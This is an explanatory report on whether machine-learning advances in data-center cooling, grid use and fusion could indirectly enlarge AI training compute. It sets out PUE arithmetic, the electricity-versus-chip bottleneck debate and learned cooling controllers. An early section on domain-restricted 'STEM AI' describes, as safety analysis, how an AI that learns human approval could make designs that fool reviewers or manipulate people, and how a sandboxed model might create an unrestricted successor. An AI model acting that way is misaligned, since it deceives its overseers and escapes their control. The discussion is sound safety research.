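# AI-driven energy and cooling advances as an indirect source of computing power for AI

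## Electricity, computing and AI limited to physical science

AI companies train their models in data centers, buildings that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and the cooling and electrical equipment they need. Training a model means running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it along the way. This work is usually measured by training compute, the total number of calculations, in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts recent training runs at the frontier of the field at around 10^26 FLOP. The final training run for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

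Machine learning can also help with electricity. Engineers have used it to cool data centers, manage power grids, time demand and control plasma, the hot fuel of a fusion machine. These appear to be physics and engineering problems that don't involve people or AI.

AI safety researchers have proposed building a domain-restricted AI, whose training data and tasks keep to a subject such as physics and leave out people and AI itself. Such a system might do valuable science while lacking the knowledge it would need to trick anyone. Even if an AI learns only physics and engineering, its energy results could in principle enlarge AI training runs, because data centers can use extra power to do more calculations. Converting watts into calculations takes fairly simple arithmetic. It is harder to determine how many watts the results would add and whether a data center is short of power in the first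 place.

### Why leave people out

In 2019, most work on making advanced AI safe assumed that the system would learn what people want, from their statements, behavior or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, argued for putting more effort into the opposite approach. Their essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*, uses "human model" for anything inside an AI that represents human preferences, judgment or behavior, and gives several reasons to be wary of such models.

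One reason is that people can check an AI's designs more reliably if it knows nothing about human judgment. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and people examine the design before it is built. If the AI knows nothing about human judgment, a design that looks good to them is fairly strong evidence of a good design. If it has learned what people approve of, its design may win approval but run badly. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, whose score becomes a worse measure of knowledge as it rises. Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely, since engineers who keep reworking a system until its designs look right are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker because it acts between versions of the system, not within one.

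Another reason is that a programming mistake might leave a system pursuing some goal without limit. It seems better for that goal to be abstract puzzle solving than something close to human welfare, where (in their toy example) a flipped sign would be horrible. A good psychological model of people also makes it much easier to predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss. A system that models people accurately is close in design to one that manipulates them.

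By 2020 the idea had a more concrete form called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in those subjects. They would then inspect its internal computations with transparency tools to confirm that it does not represent anything outside its sandbox. The approach is attractive because it may be enough to produce much of what people want from advanced AI, such as new medicines or materials.

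The proposal has known weak points. A model whose reasoning is limited to its sandbox could still, while solving a problem, create another model without that limit. A STEM AI also cannot help align later systems, meaning get them to do what people intend, because its safety comes from never reasoning about people or AI. It could therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build, for example by increasing the electricity supply for data centers, without making that AI safer.

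Kumar and Garrabrant ran into a related difficulty. It is far from obvious how a system that has solved theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing would lead to a better future if nothing in it represents what people value. They did not regard their arguments as decisive, and the arguments mostly concern the conduct of the AI itself. A controller that has learned only how heat moves through a building is poorly placed to manipulate its operator, but the operator can still use the spare power to run more chips.

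### Power, energy and PUE

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts (joules per second), and energy is the total used over time. A data center that draws 100 megawatts (MW) for 100 days uses 240 gigawatt-hours of energy. The difference matters here because a grid connection limits power, while the electricity bill depends mostly on energy. A cooling system that saves electricity on mild nights lowers the bill, but it makes no room for another chip if the data center still needs the connection's full capacity on the hottest afternoon of the year.

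Only some of a site's electricity, called the IT power, reaches the computing equipment. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical system. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total facility power divided by IT power. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Operators normally report PUE as an annual average. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates an average of 1.145 for American facilities serving AI equipment in 2024, against 1.45 for American data centers of all kinds.

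For a site with a fixed grid connection, the number that matters is peak PUE, which is PUE at maximum load. It tends to be higher than the average because cooling works hardest on hot days. *Methodology*, the guide to the research institute Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (very large cloud operators such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. Across the 99 sites in the database in mid-2026, 20.4 gigawatts (GW) of facility power supported 15.7 GW of IT power, a ratio of 1.3, though that ratio largely reflects the defaults.

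The gap between 1.145 and 1.4 is probably too large for hot weather alone to explain. Epoch AI got 1.4 by averaging two published figures. The higher one, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, is an average PUE for data centers above 30 MW in general. So 1.4 is better read as a planning assumption than as a measurement of AI sites in their least efficient hour.

The maximum gain from better cooling depends on which PUE figure is used. If a site's power connection is fixed, lowering its PUE raises IT power by the ratio of the old value to the new one. Since PUE cannot go below 1, a site at 1.4 can gain at most 40% more IT power, a site at 1.145 can gain 14.5%, and one at 1.09, Google's average in 2025, can gain 9%. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), prepared by Epoch AI for the Electric Power Research Institute, treats these gains as almost exhausted and leaves them out of its forecasts. That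 judgment is based on average PUEs for hyperscalers, so it is somewhat less convincing for a smaller operator on a hot day.

### Where a watt goes

Working mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI has also estimated how an AI data center divides its power at full load. For each watt used by the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, the whole server uses 1.53 watts. Other computing equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and the rest of the facility by a further 1.4, for a total of 2.44 watts.

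| Use of power | Multiplier | Approximate share of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1 | 41% |
| Rest of the server (processors, storage, internal links) | 1.53 | 22% |
| Other IT equipment (switches between servers, management computers) | 1.14 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 1.4 | 29% |

PUE covers only the last row. A site with a perfect PUE of 1.0 would still deliver only 57% of its electricity to the GPUs, because the servers and the network would use the rest. Dividing IT power by the wattage on a chip's data sheet therefore overcounts the chips by a factor of 1.74.

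Real sites vary around these figures. A common server with eight of Nvidia's older H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, 1.82 times the rated power of the chips alone. According to EPRI, xAI's data center in Memphis had a peak capacity of about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s. That is 1,500 watts for each 700-watt chip, or an overall multiplier of 2.1 and a GPU share of 47%. For newer equipment, about 40% is a fair central estimate of the GPU share, though it could be a few points higher.

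### From watts to training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute reconstructs the size of past training runs, multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, by each chip's peak speed, and by the fraction of that peak the run achieved. The number of chips a site can support is its IT power divided by the power each chip needs, with the server and network overhead included. Putting the second statement into the first gives an identity:

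**Training compute = (facility power ÷ PUE) × run time × chip calculations per joule × fraction of peak speed achieved**

The units are consistent, because watts times seconds gives joules, and joules times calculations per joule gives calculations. "Chip calculations per joule" is the energy efficiency of chips. For the reason above, it must be calculated here as the chip's peak speed divided by the combined power of the chip and its share of the server and network.

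The last term in the identity is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and EPRI gives 30–40%. Smith and colleagues assume 80% "utilization" for training servers, which is consistent with these lower figures because it measures how busy a server is over a year, counting active training as roughly full use. The last term measures the arithmetic completed as a share of the maximum listed on the chip's data sheet.

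The first term, facility power, is also easy to misuse. Capacity is the right measure for calculating how many chips a site can hold, but it must be used with the peak PUE and the chip's rated maximum power. Actual consumption is lower. Epoch AI puts the average draw of its AI data centers at 60–80% of capacity. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers use about half of the grid capacity they request, partly because of backup requirements, but say the figure is poorly documented.

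Take a site with a 100 MW connection and a peak PUE of 1.4. Its IT power is 71.4 MW. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from a chip research firm, lists 1,200 watts for each GB200 chip and a peak speed of 5,000 trillion calculations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses. (NVIDIA advertises twice that speed, but its figure assumes the chip can skip over zeros in the data, which training runs generally don't exploit.) With the server and network overheads the 1,200 watts become about 2,090, so:

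- the site supports roughly 34,100 chips;
- each joule of IT energy buys about 2.4 trillion calculations at peak speed;
- a run of 100 days at 40% of peak speed comes to about 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

In H100-equivalents, a unit of capacity equal to one H100 chip, the site has about 86,000.

The result is about the right size. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was trained on at least 100,000 H100s and took roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP by EPRI's estimate. For 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is half their 8-bit speed, the identity implies a run of about 117 days. EPRI puts many recent frontier runs at close to 100 days.

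The example is still rough. SemiAnalysis gives a figure of 1.87 kilowatts per GB200 chip, including cooling and other overhead, while Epoch AI's multipliers imply 2.93. Epoch AI sizes everything for peak load, which may explain some of the difference. At 1.87 kilowatts, the same connection would support about 53,500 chips, over 50% more than at 2.93. This uncertainty in the total number of chips is larger than any increase a cooling system could provide. Percentage changes are more reliable because the uncertain factors cancel when the same site is compared before and after an improvement.

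### Which term each route changes

Machine learning for cooling affects PUE. In the example, lowering the peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 raises IT power from 71.4 to 83.3 MW, which makes room for about 5,700 more chips and increases the compute of the 100-day run by 17%, to 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The improvement counts toward capacity only if it holds at the worst hour of the year.

Better use of power lines, flexible demand and fusion all raise the same term in the identity, facility power. Better use of power lines gets more electricity through existing lines, flexible demand gets a data center connected on condition that it cuts back when the grid is short, and fusion would be a new kind of power plant. Ten more megawatts for the example site would add 10% to its training compute if nothing else changed. Gains from adding power are not capped the way gains from improving PUE are. With flexible demand,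 though, the site loses a little run time whenever it cuts its load.

Better chips increase calculations per joule, which EPRI finds have been rising by 26–40% a year. Because the terms multiply, a 10% improvement in any of them increases computing power by 10%, and improvements to different terms compound.

EPRI uses a growth-rate version of the identity, with PUE and the achieved fraction of peak speed held constant. If each year training compute grows fourfold, runs lengthen by 26% and chips become 40% more efficient, then power demand must grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.3, a year. With compute growth taken as given, greater efficiency lowers the demand for electricity. But EPRI warns that more efficient hardware could also lead companies to train larger models on the same power, especially if power is what limits them.

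The energy route adds computing only if electricity is the binding constraint, meaning the input in shortest supply. The identity gives the computing that a site's electricity can support, but the site delivers the smaller of that amount and what its chips can do. The number of chips depends on how many the owner can obtain and pay for. If the owner of the example site can get only 30,000 chips this year, the connection already has room for 34,100, so a lower PUE would reduce the electricity bill but add no computing. Whether electricity supply is limiting AI training is disputed, and EPRI took the expansion plans that companies had announced by 2025 as some evidence that it was not.

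Even where power is the limiting factor, freeing some of it adds computing only after someone buys the equipment to use it. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so filling the 12 MW that better cooling freed in the example would cost around $310 million. The owner may also prefer to use the new capacity for something other than training. Epoch AI described AI's power use in 2025 as split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Smith and colleagues, who divide the uses differently, assume that training took about 35% of AI server power in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030.

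## Whether electricity is what limits AI training

Some analysts think electricity is the main obstacle to larger AI systems in the United States, while others think companies will run short of chips first.

### How much power AI uses

The largest AI data center in November 2026, an Amazon site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of IT power. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), xAI's Colossus 2 is second with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third with about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI estimates the data center figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

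The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a running list of the institute's findings. Projects under construction won't keep up that pace. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the only site Epoch AI tracks that is due to pass 2 GW, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Growing from 1,037 to 2,263 MW in about 18 months means doubling every 16 months. Another company could still beat that, because Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

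Epoch AI estimated worldwide AI power capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand. It multiplied the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 for overhead. According to International Energy Agency figures that Our World in Data reproduces, data centers of every kind used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or thousands of gigawatt-hours) in 2025, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity.

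Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, 4.7% of the country's electricity. For 2030 they forecast 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The central forecast is equivalent to an average draw of 74 GW. Because data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they request, that implies about 148 GW of grid connections. The forecast is based on expected shipments of servers and chips and does not model limits on grid power, so it does not show whether data centers could get that much electricity.

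Forecasts for AI alone have risen quickly. In 2025 EPRI and Epoch AI expected American AI capacity to grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. By July 2026 Ostrovsky was extrapolating to 100 GW.

### The case that power is scarce

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this case in terms of "speed-to-power", the time a site must wait for electricity. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait had grown to as long as seven years. CSIS held that developers cared far more about this wait than about the price of power, and that the large cloud companies already owned more chips than they could power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned on a podcast in late 2025 that he might have chips sitting in inventory that he couldn't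 plug in, Dawn reported.

CSIS roughly estimates that the amount of power American grid planners can rely on has stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen. The total capacity of the country's power plants grew by 172 GW over that period, to 1,318 GW when CSIS was writing, but much of the new capacity was wind and solar, and much of what closed was coal. Planners count each type of plant according to how much it is likely to deliver when demand peaks. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts a nuclear plant at 95% of its full output, coal at 84%, gas at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. The stagnation mattered little while demand was flat, but each new gigawatt of data centers now needs a matching gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

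Building that supply takes years. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that the company itself would want 2 GW for a single training run in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. Anthropic was asking the government for faster permits, so it had an interest in stressing the obstacles, but it took most of its waiting times from published research. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) is much more optimistic about power but gives similar waiting times.

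| Step, in the United States | Typical time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Build a large AI data center | Under 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Buy transformers or circuit breakers from domestic makers | About 3 years | Anthropic |
| Connect a new power plant to the grid | 4–6 years | Anthropic |
| Process a request for more than 200 MW from the grid | Over 4.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Order a gas turbine in 2025 and get the plant running | About 5 years or more | CSIS |
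| Complete a new transmission line | Over 10 years | Anthropic |

Reports from the fall of 2026 show little improvement. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills 2026) takes its title from a Goldman Sachs banker. Goldman counted about 2,600 GW of proposed power plants and storage waiting to connect to the American grid, more than twice the capacity already connected. It put the median time from application to operation at roughly five years. Many of these projects will never be built, so the length of the wait is a better measure of the bottleneck than the size of the queue.

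*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026), published in *Fortune* in November, reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that power to American data centers has grown by 19% a year since 2000, and grid capacity by only 2%. The gap between these rates sounds worse than it is, because data centers took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% therefore uses up about 1% of the grid a year, half of what the grid adds. However, the growth compounds, it falls on a few regions, and much of the added capacity is solar and wind.

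Local opposition has become a separate obstacle, and better physics and engineering can do very little about it. Goldman counted 86 projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed since January 2026, 76 of them directly linked to local opposition. On November 3, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026), an essay in Works in Progress, argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them. But some regions also expect to run short of generation. The Texas grid operator forecasts that it won't be able to meet demand in the summer of 2028, and in 2025 PJM, another grid operator, couldn't buy as much future capacity as it expected to need.

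### The case that chips are scarcer

In December 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in the newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Seven months later, Ostrovsky wrote in an overview for the same institute that American supply will "probably" keep up with data centers. For decades American generation didn't grow, but neither did demand, and electricity prices stayed roughly flat. Companies that can afford the chips can probably pay for new supply.

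In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 podcast interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel predicts that by 2030 the main limit on AI computing will be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips. Memory chips are also running short. Patel argues that the supply of electricity is easier to expand because more companies can provide the equipment. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it can't expand production quickly because its own suppliers can't. Electricity can come from gas turbines, converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries, and SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fueled equipment alone. If one of them has a long waiting list, a data center can buy less efficient equipment from another.

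CSIS based its argument on data from SemiAnalysis, which was tracking over 80 GW of American data center capacity that could come online by 2030. CSIS considered the power sector the biggest risk to that forecast, while Patel looks at much the same construction pipeline and expects developers to find the power. CSIS and Patel disagree mainly about how well the expensive substitutes will scale.

Market evidence from 2026 favors Patel's view, though less clearly than it first appears. In April The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that H100 rental prices had risen by around 30% since November, and that customers were turning to this older chip because they could not get newer ones. In June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put growth in the world's capacity to produce AI output at 3–4 times a year, against roughly tenfold growth in demand. Both findings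 point to a shortage of working computing power, but either a lack of chips or a lack of places to plug them in would produce one. The rise in rental prices doesn't show which is responsible, because a rented H100 comes with its power connection.

Evidence about the supply of chip parts is better. All three large memory makers told investors and customers that they had already sold most of their 2026 supply. Market analysts told Smith and colleagues that production of the silicon dies inside AI chips was limiting the market. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, demand for chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. If electricity were holding back most buyers, they would have less reason to reserve chips a year ahead.

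Shortages of chips and power can exist together. Companies order both years in advance and try to match them, so they usually run short of whichever they underestimated. In late 2025, Microsoft had too many chips for its buildings. By the following spring, buyers were competing for two-year-old chips.

### Cheap power and early power

Electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. Epoch AI has modeled a typical American data center with 1 GW of IT power, running entirely on grid electricity. It costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the servers and buildings spread over their lifetimes. The model assumes a PUE of 1.14, an average load of 71% of capacity and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. So the electricity bill comes to:

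1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kilowatt-hour ≈ $0.59 billion a year

That is 7% of the total. Servers account for about 60%, according to theCUBE Research, a market analysis firm that summarized the same model. Halving the price of electricity would save the owner about $300 million a year, enough for 3.5% more computing. Patel's figures for a single chip show a similarly small effect. Over five years, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and doubling the price of power would raise that to about $1.50. AI labs were signing two- to three-year contracts at prices up to $2.40 an hour. At $2.40, the extra ten cents would take a tenth of the seller's margin.

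Waiting for power costs far more. In the same interview, Patel and his host put the rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at $10–13 billion a year. An owner whose servers are ready but have no power connection therefore loses about $0.8–1.1 billion a month, more than a year's electricity would cost. An owner who hasn't bought the servers yet loses less, because the delay postpones the expense as well as the income. That owner loses the difference between the rent and the $8.5 billion annual cost, or roughly $125–375 million a month.

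For AI-driven energy research, the timing of a result matters much more than the money it saves. A method that cuts the electricity bill by a tenth lowers the cost of computing by 0.7%, while one that gets a finished data center connected a year sooner adds a full year of the site's computing.

### Gas generators on site

Companies are willing to pay heavily for early power, as we would expect if it is worth so much. When xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented truck-mounted gas generators that cost much more to run than a large power plant. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. CSIS cites the Memphis generators as proof that power is the binding constraint, while Ostrovsky cites the project as a reason to think that it isn't. Both readings are reasonable, because xAI was clearly short of grid power and clearly found a way around the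 shortage.

Engineers call this arrangement "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Patel expects about half of new data center capacity to be powered this way by the end of the decade. The most efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt to build, and Patel thinks developers can afford $3,500. The difference is $2 billion per gigawatt, which is small compared with the roughly $26 billion that servers and networking cost.

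It is less certain that on-site generation can grow from hundreds of megawatts to many gigawatts. A gigawatt of gas generation needs a large pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, although CSIS mentions an ExxonMobil plan for 1.5 GW of off-grid gas plants beside data centers. Companies have mostly treated on-site generation as temporary. By the time of Epoch AI's report, xAI's first Memphis site was already using grid power off-peak and its own generators at peak times. Patel counts orders for hundreds of gigawatts of generating equipment, but manufacturers still have to deliver it. Howden considers even 110 GW of off-grid power for American data centers unlikely by 2030.

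Workers may be harder to find than engines. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled labor and equipment threaten even projects backed by large technology companies. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW site in Abilene at its peak. With the same number of workers per gigawatt, building 100 GW would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has around 800,000 electricians. Patel, who is otherwise unworried about power, calls labor a "humongous" constraint but expects builders to ease it by assembling whole sections of data centers in Asian factories.

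On-site gas generation shows that a rich company can get a few hundred megawatts within months, but it is weaker evidence that a dozen such companies can each get several gigawatts at once.

### Splitting a training run between sites

A company that can't find 5 GW of power in one place could look for 500 MW in ten places. It could then split a training run between them using data parallelism, a method most large training runs already use inside a single data center. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of training data. The groups then combine their results, and every copy receives the same update. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings this way, and NVIDIA has tested a similar method on two data centers 1,000 km apart.

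Epoch AI calculated what a 10 GW run would need if a company divided it among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas plant with 300–800 MW of unused capacity. The run would use about 100 times the compute of Grok 4's. The main question is whether the sites can exchange results quickly enough:

- The imagined model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million updates. A 100-day run leaves 4.8 seconds for each.
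- Signals take about 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 km of optical fiber between the sites.
- The model has 72 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, sending an adjustment for every parameter over a link of 6 million gigabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds.

With small equipment delays, each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of the time for a batch. Even if every chip sat idle during the exchanges, the run would take only about five days longer. The link would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

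This is a calculation, and nobody has reported a run of that size across so many sites. More links mean more failures, and the company would need permits in many states. The gas plants have spare capacity only because the grid keeps them for hours of peak demand, when the data centers would have to cut back. (One estimate puts the spare capacity available to flexible data centers nationwide at 76 GW.) For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before they spread out.

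Even so, the calculation makes it hard to argue that the size of one grid connection limits the size of a training run. It also assumes the most demanding kind of training. Companies now use more of their computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks, and for generating training data, both of which are easier to divide between distant sites.

### Limits at different scales

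Power is most clearly a limit for an individual site. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, and the highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry 6–7 GW over long distances. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated from past growth that the leading system would need 9 GW in 2030. Planned sites are much smaller. Fairwater, the largest due in 2028, will have about half the capacity that Anthropic expected to want for one training run that year. Developers may have lacked the power, chips or money for a larger site, or may intend to combine several sites.

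Individual companies run short of computing power for different reasons. Microsoft was short of buildings with power in late 2025. A few months later, by Patel's account, Anthropic was short of computing power mainly because it had been cautious about signing long contracts, while OpenAI had signed with almost anyone who offered. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Third parties expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. Much of this growth comes from renting data centers that other companies build. A lab with enough money can solve its own shortage by outbidding others, but this does not increase the total supply of computing power.

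Comparing countries gives the best evidence that electricity alone isn't enough. China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, by Anthropic's figures, while the United States added several dozen. Yet in Epoch AI's April 2025 data, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of power but too few advanced chips. In the United States, where companies can buy the best chips, waiting for a grid connection is a constraint, and Anthropic expected it to start limiting AI significantly around 2028.

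Worldwide, chips look like a tighter limit than electricity in late 2026. Owners can send chips wherever power is available, and Patel sees data centers going up much faster than before in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India, although more than 70% of AI data centers are still in America. If chip factories set the world total, a megawatt freed by better engineering in Virginia mostly lets chips run there instead of elsewhere, or a few months earlier. The earlier start can be valuable to the chips' owner, but the freed megawatt adds much less to the world's AI computing than the amount it powers.

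### After 2030

Power could again limit AI training more than chips do if chip production grows as fast as Patel expects. Patel thinks that by the end of the decade the industry will be able to make enough chips for about 200 GW of new IT power a year, up from 20–30 GW in 2026. If 70% of those chips still went to American sites, the United States would have to supply another 140 GW every year, before counting cooling and electrical losses. The country added about 44 GW a year during its last boom in building gas plants, from 2001 to 2005. The supply of the engines, fuel cells and batteries on Patel's list would have to grow greatly to keep up.

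Some slower remedies might arrive in time to help. CSIS does not expect new types of nuclear reactor to contribute significantly until the mid-2030s. Around then, the coal plants that utilities have kept open for the AI boom will start closing in large numbers, and part of any new capacity will have to replace them.

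## Machine learning that runs data-center cooling

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports the best-known result for machine learning in data centers. Engineers have since tested learned controllers in commercial buildings, at Meta and in a large Chinese data center, and most of these controllers saved less than Google's. An efficient site uses a small share of its electricity for cooling, so even a large percentage cut frees little power. If the published savings held on the hottest day of the year, a site with a 1 GW grid connection could run roughly 1–5% more computing equipment.

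### How heat leaves the chip and the building

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. In a traditional data center, fans push cold air past the servers. The warmed air collects in a closed-off "hot aisle" behind the racks and returns to air-cooling units, which are large fans with coils of cold water. The water absorbs the heat and carries it to a chiller plant.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how a cooling plant works. A chiller moves heat from one loop of water to another, much as a refrigerator moves heat from its inside to the kitchen. The warmer loop runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. In cold weather, some plants can turn off the chiller's compressor and cool with the tower alone, which engineers call free cooling. This works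 only when the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach, is low enough. Hot, humid weather raises that temperature, so it is the hardest weather for cooling a data center.

Most of Meta's existing data centers use a simpler design. They take in outdoor air, filter it, mist it with water when it is too hot or dry, and blow it down to the servers. The air reaching the servers can be between 18 and 30 °C.

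The newest AI chips give off too much heat for air alone to remove, so their operators pump liquid through cold plates, metal blocks that sit on the chips. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, uses liquid for all of its cooling. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, trace the heat through three loops. The first loop carries a mixture of water and glycol through the computer cabinets and passes its heat to a second loop, which carries water. The second loop passes the heat to a third, which leads to the cooling towers.

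### Which settings a controller can change

A controller mostly works by changing setpoints, which are target values such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller or the speed of a fan. Conventional systems choose setpoints with fixed rules. Engineers write a chiller plant's rules from experience and basic physics. In server rooms, each air-cooling unit usually has its own simple controller, which reacts to the gap between a measured temperature and its target. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most data centers still work this way and that operators tune the controllers cautiously to prevent overheating.

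Cautious cooling wastes a lot of electricity because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. Slowing a fan by 10% cuts its power use by 27%. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed, using a quarter of the electricity. This probably explains why Google's operators learned from their system to spread the cooling over more equipment.

The most efficient number of chillers to run depends on how much cooling the building needs. At one plant in Luo and colleagues' study, running one chiller used less electricity than running two when the building needed about 700 kilowatts of cooling, but running two used less at 2,800 kilowatts. The settings also affect each other. Running the cooling tower's fans harder uses more electricity but gives the chillers colder water, which can reduce their electricity use by more than the fans add. With a dozen settings, changing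 weather and a changing heat load, it is hard to write rules that are close to optimal every hour.

### How a learned controller works

The controller that Luo and colleagues tested is a good example because they published most of its details. Every five minutes it goes through the same steps:

1. It reads 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flows and which machines are on.
2. It generates about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within fixed limits.
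3. For each combination, a group of neural networks predicts the plant's average power over the coming period and the most extreme value that each of 24 safety or comfort measurements will reach.
4. It discards every combination that might break a limit, with an extra margin where the networks disagree.
5. It usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. Occasionally it tries a less certain combination to gather data.
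6. It sends the settings to the building's own control system, which runs its own safety checks before applying them.

The networks retrain every day on all the data recorded so far. This is reinforcement learning on a real building, and it is slow because a day yields only about 300 examples. Old records were less useful than they looked because the previous rules had chosen the same settings again and again. The networks could therefore predict energy use well without taking the settings into account, which made them useless for choosing settings. The engineers caught the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as expected from physics.

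Much of the work involved constraints. The controller had to satisfy 59 on its settings as well as the 24 on the results, and building managers had never needed to write their constraints down so precisely. Some combinations of constraints left no permissible setting.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes similar protections that Google built into its cooling system. The system ignores settings it has low confidence in, and the local control system checks each instruction before carrying it out. Operators can take over at any time. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the site returns to its earlier control rules.

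### Trials in working buildings

The 2016 system at Google only made recommendations. Evans and Gao trained one group of neural networks on sensor records to predict a site's future PUE (total facility power divided by IT power), and two more groups to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out unsafe recommendations. They then tested the system at a live data center and published a graph of one typical day, in which PUE fell sharply when they turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off.

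Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, equal to a 15% cut in overhead, the part of PUE above 1. This implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the site's overhead, and electrical losses and other inefficiencies the rest. The on-off test is good evidence that the system worked on that site but much weaker evidence about an average year. Jadhav and Liu also note criticism that the claim lacked peer review and that outsiders could not reproduce it. They regard a later result at Google, a 17.9% cut in cooling costs, as rigorously documented. It was achieved with model predictive control, which uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead and replans at every step.

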